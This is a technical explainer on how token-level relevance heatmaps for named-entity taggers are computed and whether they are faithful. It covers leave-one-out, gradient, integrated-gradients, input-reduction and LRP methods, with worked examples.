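# Token-level relevance heatmaps for named-entity predictions: how they are made and whether they are faithful

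## What an entity tagger predicts and what a relevance heatmap shows

Named-entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them by type. The usual types are person, organisation and location, and medical systems add others such as diseases. A relevance heatmap is one way to explain a system's prediction. It colours each word of the input text according to a number that represents how much the word contributed to one particular label.

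A reader can rarely tell from the label alone why the system assigned it. *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses the example "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917". A system might label "Nicholas Romanov" as a person because Nicholas is a common first name, because a capitalised word ending in "-ov" looks like a Slavic surname, or because only people abdicate. The label is the same in all three cases, but a heatmap ought to separate them, at least roughly, by colouring the name in one case and "abdicated" in another.

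### One label per token

An entity tagger gives a label to every token (a word or a piece of a word), and a simple program then reads the entities off the labels. *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* (Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2016) describes the two common sets of labels. With BIO tags, B marks the first token of an entity, I marks later tokens and O marks tokens outside any entity. The sentence "Maria Lopez works at Ford in Detroit" gets the tags B-PER, I-PER, O, O, B-ORG, O, B-LOC. The IOBES variant also marks last tokens (E) and single-token entities (S), so "Lopez" becomes E-PER and "Ford" becomes S-ORG. Lample and colleagues used IOBES but saw no significant gain from it.

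A typical modern tagger works in four steps:

1. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens. BERT, the language model that *BERT* (2018) introduced and that many taggers build on, has a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces, so a rare surname may come out as two or three tokens.
2. An encoder, which is the main body of the network, turns each token into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it.
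3. A final layer turns each list into one raw score per tag. These raw scores are the logits.
4. The softmax function converts the logits at each token into probabilities that add up to 1, and the tagger picks the most probable tag.

Where a word consists of several pieces, the BERT tagger takes the label from the first piece and ignores the rest.

Some taggers replace the fourth step with a conditional random field, or CRF layer, which scores whole sequences of tags. Lample and colleagues write the score of a tag sequence y for a sentence X as

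s(X, y) = Σ P(i, yᵢ) + Σ A(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁)

Here P(i, yᵢ) is the encoder's score for tag yᵢ at token i, and A(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁) is a learned score for moving from one tag to the next. The tagger outputs the tag sequence with the highest total score. The second sum is included because tags constrain each other. For instance, I-PER cannot follow B-LOC, and a tagger that predicts each token's tag separately cannot account for that.

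The CRF layer is optional. *Portuguese Named Entity Recognition using BERT-CRF* (2019) adds one on top of BERT, while the original BERT experiments did not use one and still reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, out of 100) of 92.8 on CoNLL-2003, a standard set of English news. According to *Constrained Decoding for Computationally Efficient Named Entity Recognition Taggers* (2020), the CRF does little more than enforce the rules of the tagging scheme once the encoder is good enough, and a tagger can instead forbid illegal transitions when it picks its tags. The layer still matters for explanations, because a tagger with a CRF can reject the encoder's highest-scoring tag for "Ford" in favour of one that fits better with the neighbouring tags. An explanation of the encoder's score at "Ford" therefore leaves out part of the decision.

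*DeformAr* (2025), a study of how to evaluate entity taggers, notes that most explanation methods come from text classification, where each text has one label, and that tagging calls for analysis of individual tokens. LIME, a popular method that removes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the results, assumes one label for the whole text. *xDBTagger* (2022), a system for putting plain-language questions to databases, therefore uses a wrapper that selects one token, runs LIME on that token's label and repeats the process for the next. The LIME code in ferret, a Python library of explanation methods, accepts a target token as well as a target label.

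### Attribution scores and the "Ford" example

Every heatmap starts from a target score, which is the one number to explain. An attribution score is the number that a method then gives each input token for its contribution to the target. The simplest way to get one is to hide a token and see how far the target falls:

attribution score of token i = target score for the full text − target score with token i masked

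This is the leave-one-out score. Suppose a tagger reads "Maria Lopez works at Ford in Detroit" and gives B-ORG at "Ford" a probability of 0.92. Masking one word at a time with a neutral placeholder produces the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| Masked word | Probability of B-ORG at "Ford" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.92 | |
| Ford | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| at | 0.80 | 0.12 |
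| works | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Detroit | 0.93 | −0.01 |

With red for positive scores and blue for negative ones, "Ford" would be strong red, "at" pale pink and "works" a barely visible pink. "Detroit" would be a blue so faint that few readers would notice it. The example leaves out "Maria", "Lopez" and "in", which stay white.

The name matters most here, but the tagger still gives B-ORG a probability of 0.40 when the name is hidden. The surrounding words must therefore supply some evidence, much as they do in "The CEO of X resigned", which Agarwal and colleagues use to show that context can determine a name's type whatever the name is. The four scores add up to 0.69, not 0.92. They come from four separate experiments, so they are not shares of a whole. Leave-one-out scores can also miss evidence that occurs twice. If two words give the same clue, hiding either one may change nothing, so both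 stay white on the heatmap.

The labelled token needs care. Deleting "at" moves every later word up one place but leaves a sentence the tagger can still process, whereas deleting "Ford" removes the position where the tagger was to predict B-ORG. The fifth token is now "in", and its probability of being an organisation is irrelevant to the prediction for "Ford". A placeholder keeps the position, so its B-ORG probability can still be compared with 0.92. Text classifiers do not have this problem, because their label belongs to the whole text, but a tool that deletes words by default will fail on taggers at the word readers most want to know about. The LIME code in ferret masks words by default.

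Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, were early users of such scores for text. They erased one word at a time from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. Some scores were negative, meaning the model did better without the word. One such word was "skip", which is more typical of negative remarks, in the positive remark "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". Their word-level results concern only sentiment. For entity tagging, they erased single dimensions of the word vectors, which reveals something about the vectors but does not produce a heatmap of the sentence. They also measured the effect on the correct label, whereas a heatmap for a tagger usually explains the label the tagger chose, right or wrong.

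### Which number to explain

The request "Explain why Ford is an organisation" could refer to any of at least four target scores: the logit of B-ORG at "Ford", the tag's probability, its margin over some other tag, or a score for the whole entity.

The difference between logit and probability is a matter of algebra. Softmax computes the probability of tag c from the logits z as

y_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j)

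Adding the same amount t to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(t). Suppose that masking "works" lowers every logit at "Ford" by 2. The leave-one-out score of "works" is then 2 if the target is the logit, so the heatmap colours the word, and 0 if the target is the probability, so the heatmap leaves it white.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive this for methods that build heatmaps from gradients. They point out that two trained models can have identical outputs around a given input and still produce very different heatmaps if the target is the logit. They generally prefer probabilities, except for methods whose gradients vanish when a probability is close to 1. Leave-one-out scores have a milder form of this problem. When masking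 a word lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the score is only 0.009, but the odds have fallen about tenfold. Lerma and Lucas had image classifiers in mind, but the algebra holds for any softmax, including the one at each token of a tagger without a CRF layer. In experiments reported in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), also on images, gradient-based results fluctuated significantly between the two targets, which suggests that the choice matters in practice.

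A margin can be used to explain why the model chose one output instead of another. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, subtract the leave-one-out score for the alternative from the leave-one-out score for the actual output. In their example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Without an alternative, methods usually give the most weight to the last word before the prediction. When the alternative is "crying", the word "dog" stands out, and when it is "walking", "stop" does. In their tests on two language models, these contrastive scores matched known grammatical evidence better overall than ordinary scores did. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, had already applied the same idea to text classifiers. It also suits taggers, though the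 benefit may be smaller because a tagger chooses among perhaps a dozen tags, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of words.

In the "Ford" example there are two obvious alternatives. The tagger could have seen no entity at all (O), or it could have taken Ford for a surname (B-PER). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the full sentence gives O a probability of 0.02 and B-PER 0.03. Masking "at" lowers B-ORG from 0.92 to 0.80, and all of the lost 0.12 goes to B-PER, which rises to 0.15. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the sums are short:

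- Against O, the margin falls from ln(0.92/0.02) = 3.83 to ln(0.80/0.02) = 3.69, and "at" scores 0.14.
- Against B-PER, the margin falls from ln(0.92/0.03) = 3.42 to ln(0.80/0.15) = 1.67, and "at" scores 1.75.

The word "at" gives almost no evidence that Ford is a name, but considerable evidence that it is not a person's name. A heatmap of the plain probability combines both effects into one pale pink. Margins between logits keep them separate, and also cancel any shift common to all logits.

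Some names span more than one token. For "Maria Lopez", the tagger predicts B-PER for "Maria" and I-PER for "Lopez", and a heatmap for B-PER explains only why a person's name begins at "Maria". The main evidence for I-PER may well be the word "Maria" just before "Lopez". *EXSEQREG* (Güngör, Güngör and Uskudarli, 2020) addresses this by combining the tag scores across a name into one probability per entity type.

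### From scores to colours

The same scores can produce different heatmaps, depending first on how the software combines word pieces. If a surname consists of two tokens with scores of 0.30 and −0.10, the whole word gets 0.20 when the software adds them, 0.10 when it averages them and 0.30 when it keeps the larger one. Masking both pieces at once would give a different score, probably the most useful one, because it corresponds to hiding the whole word. Merging also hides the separate contribution of word endings, which matters in languages where endings carry information. In Turkish, an apostrophe separates a name from its case ending, as in "Stadyumu'nda" ("at the stadium"). *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) keeps the pieces separate in its heatmaps for Turkish entity tagging, and sequences of an apostrophe and a case ending were among the tokens with the highest weights,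 along with month names and the numerals in dates.

A heatmap can also keep or drop the sign of each score. Many show absolute values in a single colour, which is easier to read but gives evidence for a label and evidence against it the same shade. This hardly matters for "Detroit" at −0.01, but a word at −0.40 would look like evidence for the label when it is evidence against it.

Scaling probably misleads more readers than anything else. Software often divides the scores by the largest one in the sentence, so the top word gets the full colour. "Ford" would then get 1.00, "at" 0.23 and "works" 0.12. The top word would be just as bright in a sentence where no word scored above 0.03, even though masking any single word there made almost no difference. The Turkish study used one colour scale for all its panels, so readers can compare sentences, but those with low scores look almost blank.

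Designers may also set a cut-off below which words stay white. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) complain in *What You Read is What You Classify* that existing methods either pick out scattered tokens or give many tokens a low score. A cut-off of 0.10 simplifies the "Ford" heatmap by leaving "works" white, but readers then can't tell a word with a small effect from a word with none.

Correct scores can even appear on unreadable words. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, tested the standard plots for LIME and SHAP, another widely used attribution method, on Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian. They ran text-recognition software on 200 plotted words per language and found character error rates between 0.820 and 0.979. The scores were valid, but the letters appeared in the wrong order or, in the Arabic-based scripts, were not joined. Zia and Malik worked with classifiers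 of offensive language, but they traced the fault to the plotting library, so entity-tagger plots made with the same library would have it too.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The "Ford" heatmap looks right to readers because it fits what they know about English. The company name is the darkest word, "works at" supports it, and "Detroit" is irrelevant. Readers would judge it right just as readily if somebody had coloured the words by hand.

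In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for distinguishing an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the heatmaps that look sensible and distrust the others, and they make better decisions as a result. The heatmaps are still unfaithful, because the highlighted tokens had no bearing on the prediction.

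The opposite is just as possible. If a tagger has simply learned that "Nicholas" is a first name, a faithful heatmap for the Romanov sentence would leave "abdicated" white. A reader might conclude that the explanation method is poor, although the tagger is ignoring the verb. People who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, so Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness.

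They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so anyone who looks long enough will find an input on which it is wrong. Proving that a method is not perfectly faithful is therefore easy and not very informative. It is more useful to ask for which models, tasks and inputs the method is faithful enough. There is still no settled way to measure the degree of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

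A recent definition is more concrete. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call a method faithful for a given model and a given set of interventions (changes to the input or to the model's internal state) if it meets two conditions:

- agreement: the scores predict the observed effects of the interventions, within a stated tolerance;
- validity: the model's training covered the altered states that those interventions produce.

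Their own score for input tokens has the same form as the leave-one-out score above, with the logit as its target.

Leave-one-out scores automatically meet the first condition for masking one word at a time, because each score is the effect of masking that word. A real test needs an intervention that was not used to compute the scores. Adding the scores of "at" and "works" predicts that masking both will lower the probability by 0.18, to 0.74. If the tagger returned 0.55 (another invented number), the prediction would be off by 0.19, and the heatmap would have understated how much the tagger relies on the phrase. The result also holds only for the intervention tested. Scores that predict the effect of masking well may predict poorly what happens when "Boeing" replaces "Ford".

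The second condition is a problem for many existing taggers. BERT's developers trained it to fill in gaps by selecting 15% of the tokens at random and replacing most of these with a mask token. That token does not appear during fine-tuning, when the model learns to tag entities, so a BERT tagger has never been trained to choose between B-ORG and O with a mask in the input. The 0.40 for a hidden "Ford" might reflect the evidence in "works at", or it might only reflect how the tagger reacts to unfamiliar input, and we can't tell which from the number alone. The tagger of Lample and colleagues is slightly better prepared for hidden words, because during training they replaced words that occur only once with a vector for unknown words half of the time. But this tagger also builds a second vector from the letters of each word, and the replacement does not hide those letters.

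Madsen and colleagues solve the problem by including masks in training from the start, as they did for their own language model, Steerling-8B. Their definition favours models of this type, but the worry about unfamiliar inputs is older than their model and applies to any method that hides words. They regard masking during fine-tuning as a weaker but workable alternative. The developer of an entity tagger could fine-tune the tagger this way, hiding some words at random while keeping the correct tags, but the heatmaps would then explain the retrained tagger rather than the one already in use.

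## AllenNLP Interpret and Captum: heatmaps made from gradients

Leave-one-out scoring runs the tagger once for every word, while gradient methods can score all the words with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Gradient methods also leave the text intact, so the word being labelled stays in the input.

A tagger first looks up an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, for each token. Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i, x the embeddings of the whole sentence, and f(x) the target score, for instance the logit of B-ORG at "Ford". The gradient ∇ᵢf(x) contains one slope for each number in xᵢ. The slope is the rate at which the B-ORG score at "Ford" changes when that number increases slightly. Every token has such a gradient, including "Ford" itself.

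### Four scores from gradients

The common methods differ in what they do with the slopes:

- gradient norm: ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes;
- gradient times input: xᵢ · ∇ᵢf(x), where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products;
- SmoothGrad: ‖(1/n) Σₖ ∇ᵢf(x + εₖ)‖, the norm of the average gradient over n copies of the input, each with different random noise εₖ;
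- integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the real input, then multiplies it by the difference between the two.

The differences show up in a small function, f = x₁ · x₂. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the output is 6. The slope for x₁ is x₂, which is 3, and the slope for x₂ is x₁, which is 2. Gradient times input therefore gives 2 × 3 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 for x₂, and the two scores add up to 12, twice the output.

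Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 follows the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), whose points are (2α, 3α) for α from 0 to 1. The slope for x₁ along this line is 3α, which averages 1.5, so the score for x₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so the score for x₂ is 3 × 1 = 3.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 2 | 5 |
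| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |

SmoothGrad changes nothing here because the noise averages out. It is meant for functions whose gradients vary sharply between nearby inputs. *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced the method for images and evaluated it by the visual coherence of the resulting maps, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the usual amount of noise is 10–20% of the range of pixel values.

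The gradient times input scores of 6 and 6 are correct, and they equal the leave-one-out scores, since setting either input to 0 takes the output from 6 to 0. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) uses gradient times input as a fast approximation to leave-one-out for this reason. The match is exact in the example only because the function is a straight line in each input separately, and a neural network is not.

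Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, a property they call completeness. If B-ORG at "Ford" has a probability of 0.92 with the input and 0.02 with the baseline, the scores of all tokens add up to 0.90.

Completeness also solves a problem with flat functions. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient norm and gradient times input are both 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients includes the slopes between 0 and 1, so it gives x a score of 1. A similar problem arises when the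 target is the probability of B-ORG and the tagger is almost certain of that tag, because the probability is then nearly flat.

Two methods can divide the same output differently among the inputs, even when both sets of scores add up to that output. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, while the Shapley method, on which SHAP builds, assigns one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one division over the other is somewhat subjective.

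Software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total of the scores within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. With their formula and 20 points, the example above gives 3.15 for each input and a total of 6.30, which is 5% too high. A user can compare the two totals for any heatmap and add points if the gap is too large. In *GrAInS* (2025), which uses token scores to steer language models, integrated gradients were more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad.

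### Choosing a baseline

Integrated gradients explains the difference between the model's output for the sentence and its output for the baseline, so the scores depend on the baseline. In the example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the scores from 3 and 3 to 2 and 3, which makes x₂ look more important than x₁. The scores now add up to 5 instead of 6 because the output at the new baseline is 1.

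Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. For images they use a black picture, and for text they set every embedding to zero. No word has an all-zero embedding, so this baseline is not a valid text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding naturally represents a complete lack of importance. *More Than Words* (2021), a study of text classifiers, instead uses the embedding of the token for unknown words.

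The documentation for Captum, a library discussed below, lists the unknown-word token and the padding token as common baselines for text inputs. The default is the token numbered 0, which is the padding token in BERT's vocabulary but the start-of-text marker in the vocabulary of RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. So two people who both keep the default may be using different baselines.

For taggers, the near-zero condition is easy to meet when the target is B-ORG, since a sentence without words contains no organisation, but much harder when the target is O. Suppose a developer wants to know why a tagger missed a name and gave O a probability of 0.97. If the empty baseline already gives O 0.95 at that position, the integrated gradients scores for the words add up to only 0.02. A margin between O and the correct tag would be a better target.

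### One score per token

The dot products above add up the contributions of all the embedding dimensions, keeping their signs. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) defines a word's score as this sum. A norm squares the contributions before adding them, so every score is positive. If a token's embedding had only two dimensions, with contributions of 0.30 and −0.28, the sum would be 0.02 and the norm 0.41. The token would be almost white on a heatmap of sums and probably among the darkest on a heatmap of norms.

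There is no standard way to compute a token's relevance score from gradients. A University of Washington lecture lists the gradient's sum, its norm and its dot product with the embedding as options, and leaves open whether to take the gradient of the probability, the logit or the loss. Published heatmaps are hard to compare unless their makers state which options they used.

### AllenNLP Interpret

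*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for models built with AllenNLP, a language-processing library from the Allen Institute for AI. The toolkit makes heatmaps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Its SmoothGrad adds a little noise to every embedding, and its integrated gradients start from all-zero embeddings. The toolkit takes the norm in all three cases, so its integrated-gradients heatmaps lose the sign of each score, and the scores no longer add up to the difference from the baseline.

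The heatmap is made from the gradient of the loss, treating the model's own prediction as the correct answer. For a single tag with probability p, the loss is −ln p, and its gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by −1/p. With plain gradients, that factor is the same for every word in the sentence, so the relative colours are the same as they would be with the gradient of p. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients average over many versions of the input, each with its own p, so their relative colours can differ between the loss and the probability.

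AllenNLP explains each predicted entity in a sentence separately. The documentation for its *sentence tagger* uses the example "Mary went to Seattle to visit Microsoft Research". The software makes three copies of the sentence, one for each predicted entity, and in each copy labels every token outside that entity as O. It then computes the loss only on the entity's own tokens, so the heatmap for "Microsoft Research" explains the tags of both words together. AllenNLP's tagger with a CRF layer, *crf_tagger*, has an option to ignore the loss on O tags for the same purpose.

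Wallace and colleagues' published entity example uses input reduction rather than a heatmap. This procedure removes as many words as possible without changing the prediction. In their example, "named" is sufficient for the person tag, "at" for the organisation tag, and "in downtown" for the location tag. They list "in downtown" as a decision rule the model uses to predict a location.

### How input reduction works

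Feng and colleagues devised input reduction for models that give one answer per input. AllenNLP adapted it for taggers. A copy of the AllenNLP source code on Hugging Face contains these steps:

1. Run the tagger, pick one predicted entity and record its tags.
2. Compute the gradient norm of every token for those tags.
3. Exclude the entity's own tokens from removal.
4. Make up to three shortened copies of the sentence, each without one of the three remaining tokens that have the smallest norms.
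5. Run the tagger on each copy and discard any copy in which the entity's tags have changed.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the surviving copies, keeping at most three at a time, until no further removal preserves the tags or only the entity is left.

Step 3 avoids the difficulty of deleting the labelled word. It also means that, in the published example, the phrase "in downtown" is sufficient for a location tag only while the place name is still there. According to AllenNLP's documentation, this special treatment of taggers is brittle because the code recognises a tagger by looking for a field called "tags".

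If the published example came from this code, removing just "in" or just "downtown" must have changed the tag, because otherwise the procedure would have kept removing words. It stopped before running the tagger on the name alone, so the example doesn't show whether the name would have been tagged as a location without any context.

### When the leftover words make no sense

Feng and colleagues tested input reduction on models for three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), judging whether a second sentence follows from a first or contradicts it (SNLI), and answering questions about pictures (VQA). They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI. At each step they removed words with low gradient-times-input scores, keeping up to five shortened versions at a time.

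The inputs often shrank to one or two words. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the model still found the right answer in the paragraph, while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In SNLI, "Two man is dancing on the street" became "dancing", and the model still predicted a contradiction, though its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706. Across the full validation sets, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

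People could not do the same. Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers 200 examples per task, and the workers' accuracy on SQuAD dropped from 80.58 to 31.72 when they saw only the reduced question. The workers also chose between the reduced input and one of the same length made by removing words at random, and on most tasks their choices were split about evenly.

The words that remained did not match the heatmaps either. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" had the lowest gradient score and was removed first, although without it no reader can tell which team the question is about. Removing words also changed the heatmaps. In "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", leave-one-out ranked "advertisement" as the most important word after one removal and the least important after two. A heatmap of the full sentence is therefore a poor guide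 to how the model behaves when several words are missing.

Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence. Ordinary training raises a model's confidence in the right answer but doesn't teach it to be less confident about a fragment. That may not be the full explanation, because when they gave reduced SNLI sentences to a second model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. The effect of the leftover words is therefore not limited to one network, and some of them may be real clues that both models learned from the same data.

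Their remedy is to train the model to be unsure about reduced inputs. They fine-tuned each model to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum is the usual reward for correct labels y on normal inputs x. The second is the entropy H of the predictions on reduced inputs x̃, which is highest when all answers are equally probable, and λ sets the balance between the two. Accuracy on normal inputs changed by less than one point on all three tasks. The reduced inputs became longer and mostly easier for people:

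| | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of reduced input, before | 2.27 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| Average length of reduced input, after | 4.97 | 2.20 | 2.87 |
| Human accuracy on full input | 80.58 | 76.40 | 76.11 |
| Human accuracy on reduced input, before | 31.72 | 27.66 | 40.60 |
| Human accuracy on reduced input, after | 51.61 | 32.37 | 51.85 |

The human figures for SNLI cover only sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. For neutral pairs, accuracy on reduced inputs fell slightly, from 52.66% to 50.50%. People also still did far worse on the reduced SQuAD questions than on the full ones. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs did not help, so the gain came from using the inputs on which the model was wrongly confident.

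### Is "in downtown" a decision rule?

The same kind of procedure produced "in downtown" for a tagger and "did" for a question-answering model. The word "did" is plainly not a rule for finding the answer "Colorado Springs experiments". The phrase "in downtown" looks like a rule because English speakers know that place names follow it. That makes the explanation plausible, but it does not show that the model relied on the phrase in the full sentence.

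Taggers may give better results for two reasons. The name always stays in the text, and "in downtown" followed by a place name is ordinary English, unlike "did" on its own. A tagger can also predict O when it finds no evidence, whereas the SQuAD model had to choose some answer. Feng and colleagues found similar results on sentiment analysis and quiz questions, where the input is a single text, but they did not test an entity tagger. We don't yet know how often reduction leaves nonsense around a name.

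The two versions also rank words differently. Feng and colleagues use signed scores, so they first remove words that count against the prediction. AllenNLP uses a norm, which has no sign, so such words may remain until almost the end. The surviving words may then include some that lower the tagger's confidence.

If "in downtown" triggers the location tag as a general rule, the model should also give that tag to invented names and company names that follow the phrase, and perhaps even to "traffic". Replacing the phrase with "according to" should remove the tag from many of the same names. These predictions are easy to test, but Wallace and colleagues report one example and no test of this kind. Their example supports only the narrower claim that in one sentence, with the name in place, those two words were enough to keep the tag.

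Sundararajan and colleagues had already used heatmaps to look for rules in a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need. Integrated gradients highlighted "how many" for numeric answers, as expected, but also "charles" for yes/no questions. The researchers called the second association an undesirable correlation. Both terms are candidates for further testing, and the model is no less likely to use "charles" than "how many".

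### Captum and a cybersecurity tagger

Captum is an open-source library for models written in PyTorch, a neural network framework. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes the library's gradient-based and perturbation-based methods, along with metrics for evaluating them. Unlike AllenNLP Interpret, the library is not limited to language, so users have to define the target for an entity tagger themselves.

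Silvestri, Damiano and colleagues (2025), in *Towards explainability framework for cybersecurity domain*, applied it to a tagger for security reports. The tagger is a fine-tuned version of SecureBERT, a RoBERTa-type model trained on cybersecurity text. They combined two datasets, APTNER and CyNER, into one with 347,779 tokens, BIO tags and six entity types, including malware, vulnerabilities and indicators (traces of an attack, such as a malicious web address).

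They list five methods from Captum: integrated gradients, a version of it for individual layers, feature ablation (replacing tokens and measuring the change), GradientShap and LIME. They call the first two particularly relevant. But they don't state which method produced their token scores, which baseline they used, or whether the scores are averages over many sentences. These are the most influential tokens they report:

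| Entity type | Top token | Place in the example given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | APT | start of the name "APT29" | 0.82 |
| Vulnerability | CVE- | start of the catalogue number "CVE-2023-1234" | 0.79 |
| Indicator | http:// | start of a harmful web address | 0.75 |
| System | Windows | name of the operating system | 0.68 |
| Organisation | Microsoft | name of the company | 0.61 |

All five are name tokens. The result is believable, since "CVE-" is the standard prefix for catalogued vulnerabilities and a simple text search would use it too. But readers would have expected this result, so they learn little about the model from it. The table also contains no context tokens, which might have shown how the tagger handles a name without such a prefix.

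The findings by layer are harder to interpret. Silvestri and colleagues attribute most of the contribution for malware (59.0%), vulnerabilities (68.1%) and indicators (66.4%) to layers 9–12, the deepest third of the network. For the category "Other", 69.7% comes from layers 1–4. They conclude that the deepest layers are essential for recognising the three main types.

Integrated gradients does not produce such percentages by itself. Each layer of this kind of network passes its complete output to the next, so the tagger's predictions depend fully on the output of any one layer, whether layer 4 or layer 12. By completeness, the signed scores at either layer add up to the same total. The formula that Silvestri and colleagues print omits the multiplication by the difference from the baseline, so its scores have no fixed total. The percentages must then depend on how they combined the slopes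 within each layer, which they do not describe.

They did not test faithfulness. They mention that some tokens received misplaced attributions, but don't count them, and suggest that the model may overfit to context. They also say the analysis exposed a shortage of examples of security teams, an entity type with only 1,345 labelled cases, though counting the labels would show this without a heatmap. With little extra work, they could have masked "CVE-" throughout the test set and counted how many vulnerability tags disappeared, then done the same with a low-scoring token for comparison. Feature ablation, one of the methods they list, does this masking.

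## Layer-wise relevance propagation: tracing a tag's score back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of one tag and divides it among the units (single numbers the network computes) in the layer below. It then divides each unit's share among the units in the next layer down, and so on until it reaches the word embeddings. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced the method for images in 2015. Like plain gradients, LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, but it replaces the slopes with a separate rule for each type of layer.

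### How one unit passes on its relevance

Most units compute a weighted sum. Unit j multiplies each input aᵢ by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds up the products and adds a constant bⱼ, the bias. Call the result zⱼ. If the unit has relevance Rⱼ, the epsilon rule gives input i the share

R(i←j) = aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

where ε is a small positive number such as 0.001. An input that feeds several units adds up its shares from all of them.

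Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.6 and −0.2, no bias and a relevance of 1. The products are 1.2 and −0.2, and their sum is 1.0. If we ignore ε, the first input receives 1.2/1.0 × 1 = 1.2 and the second receives −0.2. The first input receives more than the unit's total relevance because its share offsets the second's negative share.

The two shares add up to 1, the relevance of the unit. This is the conservation property. If it holds at every unit, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the input scores add up to the target score f(x). Unlike the completeness of integrated gradients, conservation needs no baseline.

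In practice, some relevance is lost because of the ε, which prevents division by numbers close to zero. Such numbers occur when the products nearly cancel. If the second weight were −1.19, the sum would be 0.01 and the inputs would receive 120 and −119. An ε of 0.01 halves these to 60 and −59.5, so they add up to 0.5 instead of 1.

The bias can receive a share too. With a bias of 1, the unit in the example has a sum of 2.0, so the inputs receive 0.6 and −0.1 and the bias receives 0.5. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) preserves the total by dividing the bias's share equally among the inputs, which would then receive 0.85 and 0.15. The total is 1 again, but the second input has a positive score even though it lowered the sum, so conserving the total does not guarantee faithfulness.

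### From a tag to the words

To explain B-ORG at "Ford", LRP would use that tag's logit at "Ford" as the starting relevance and set every other tag, there and at other positions, to 0. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) does the same with the classes of a text classifier. *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization* (2019) also starts from the score before the softmax. When the relevance reaches the input, each dimension of a word's embedding has a signed score, and the word's score is the sum of these.

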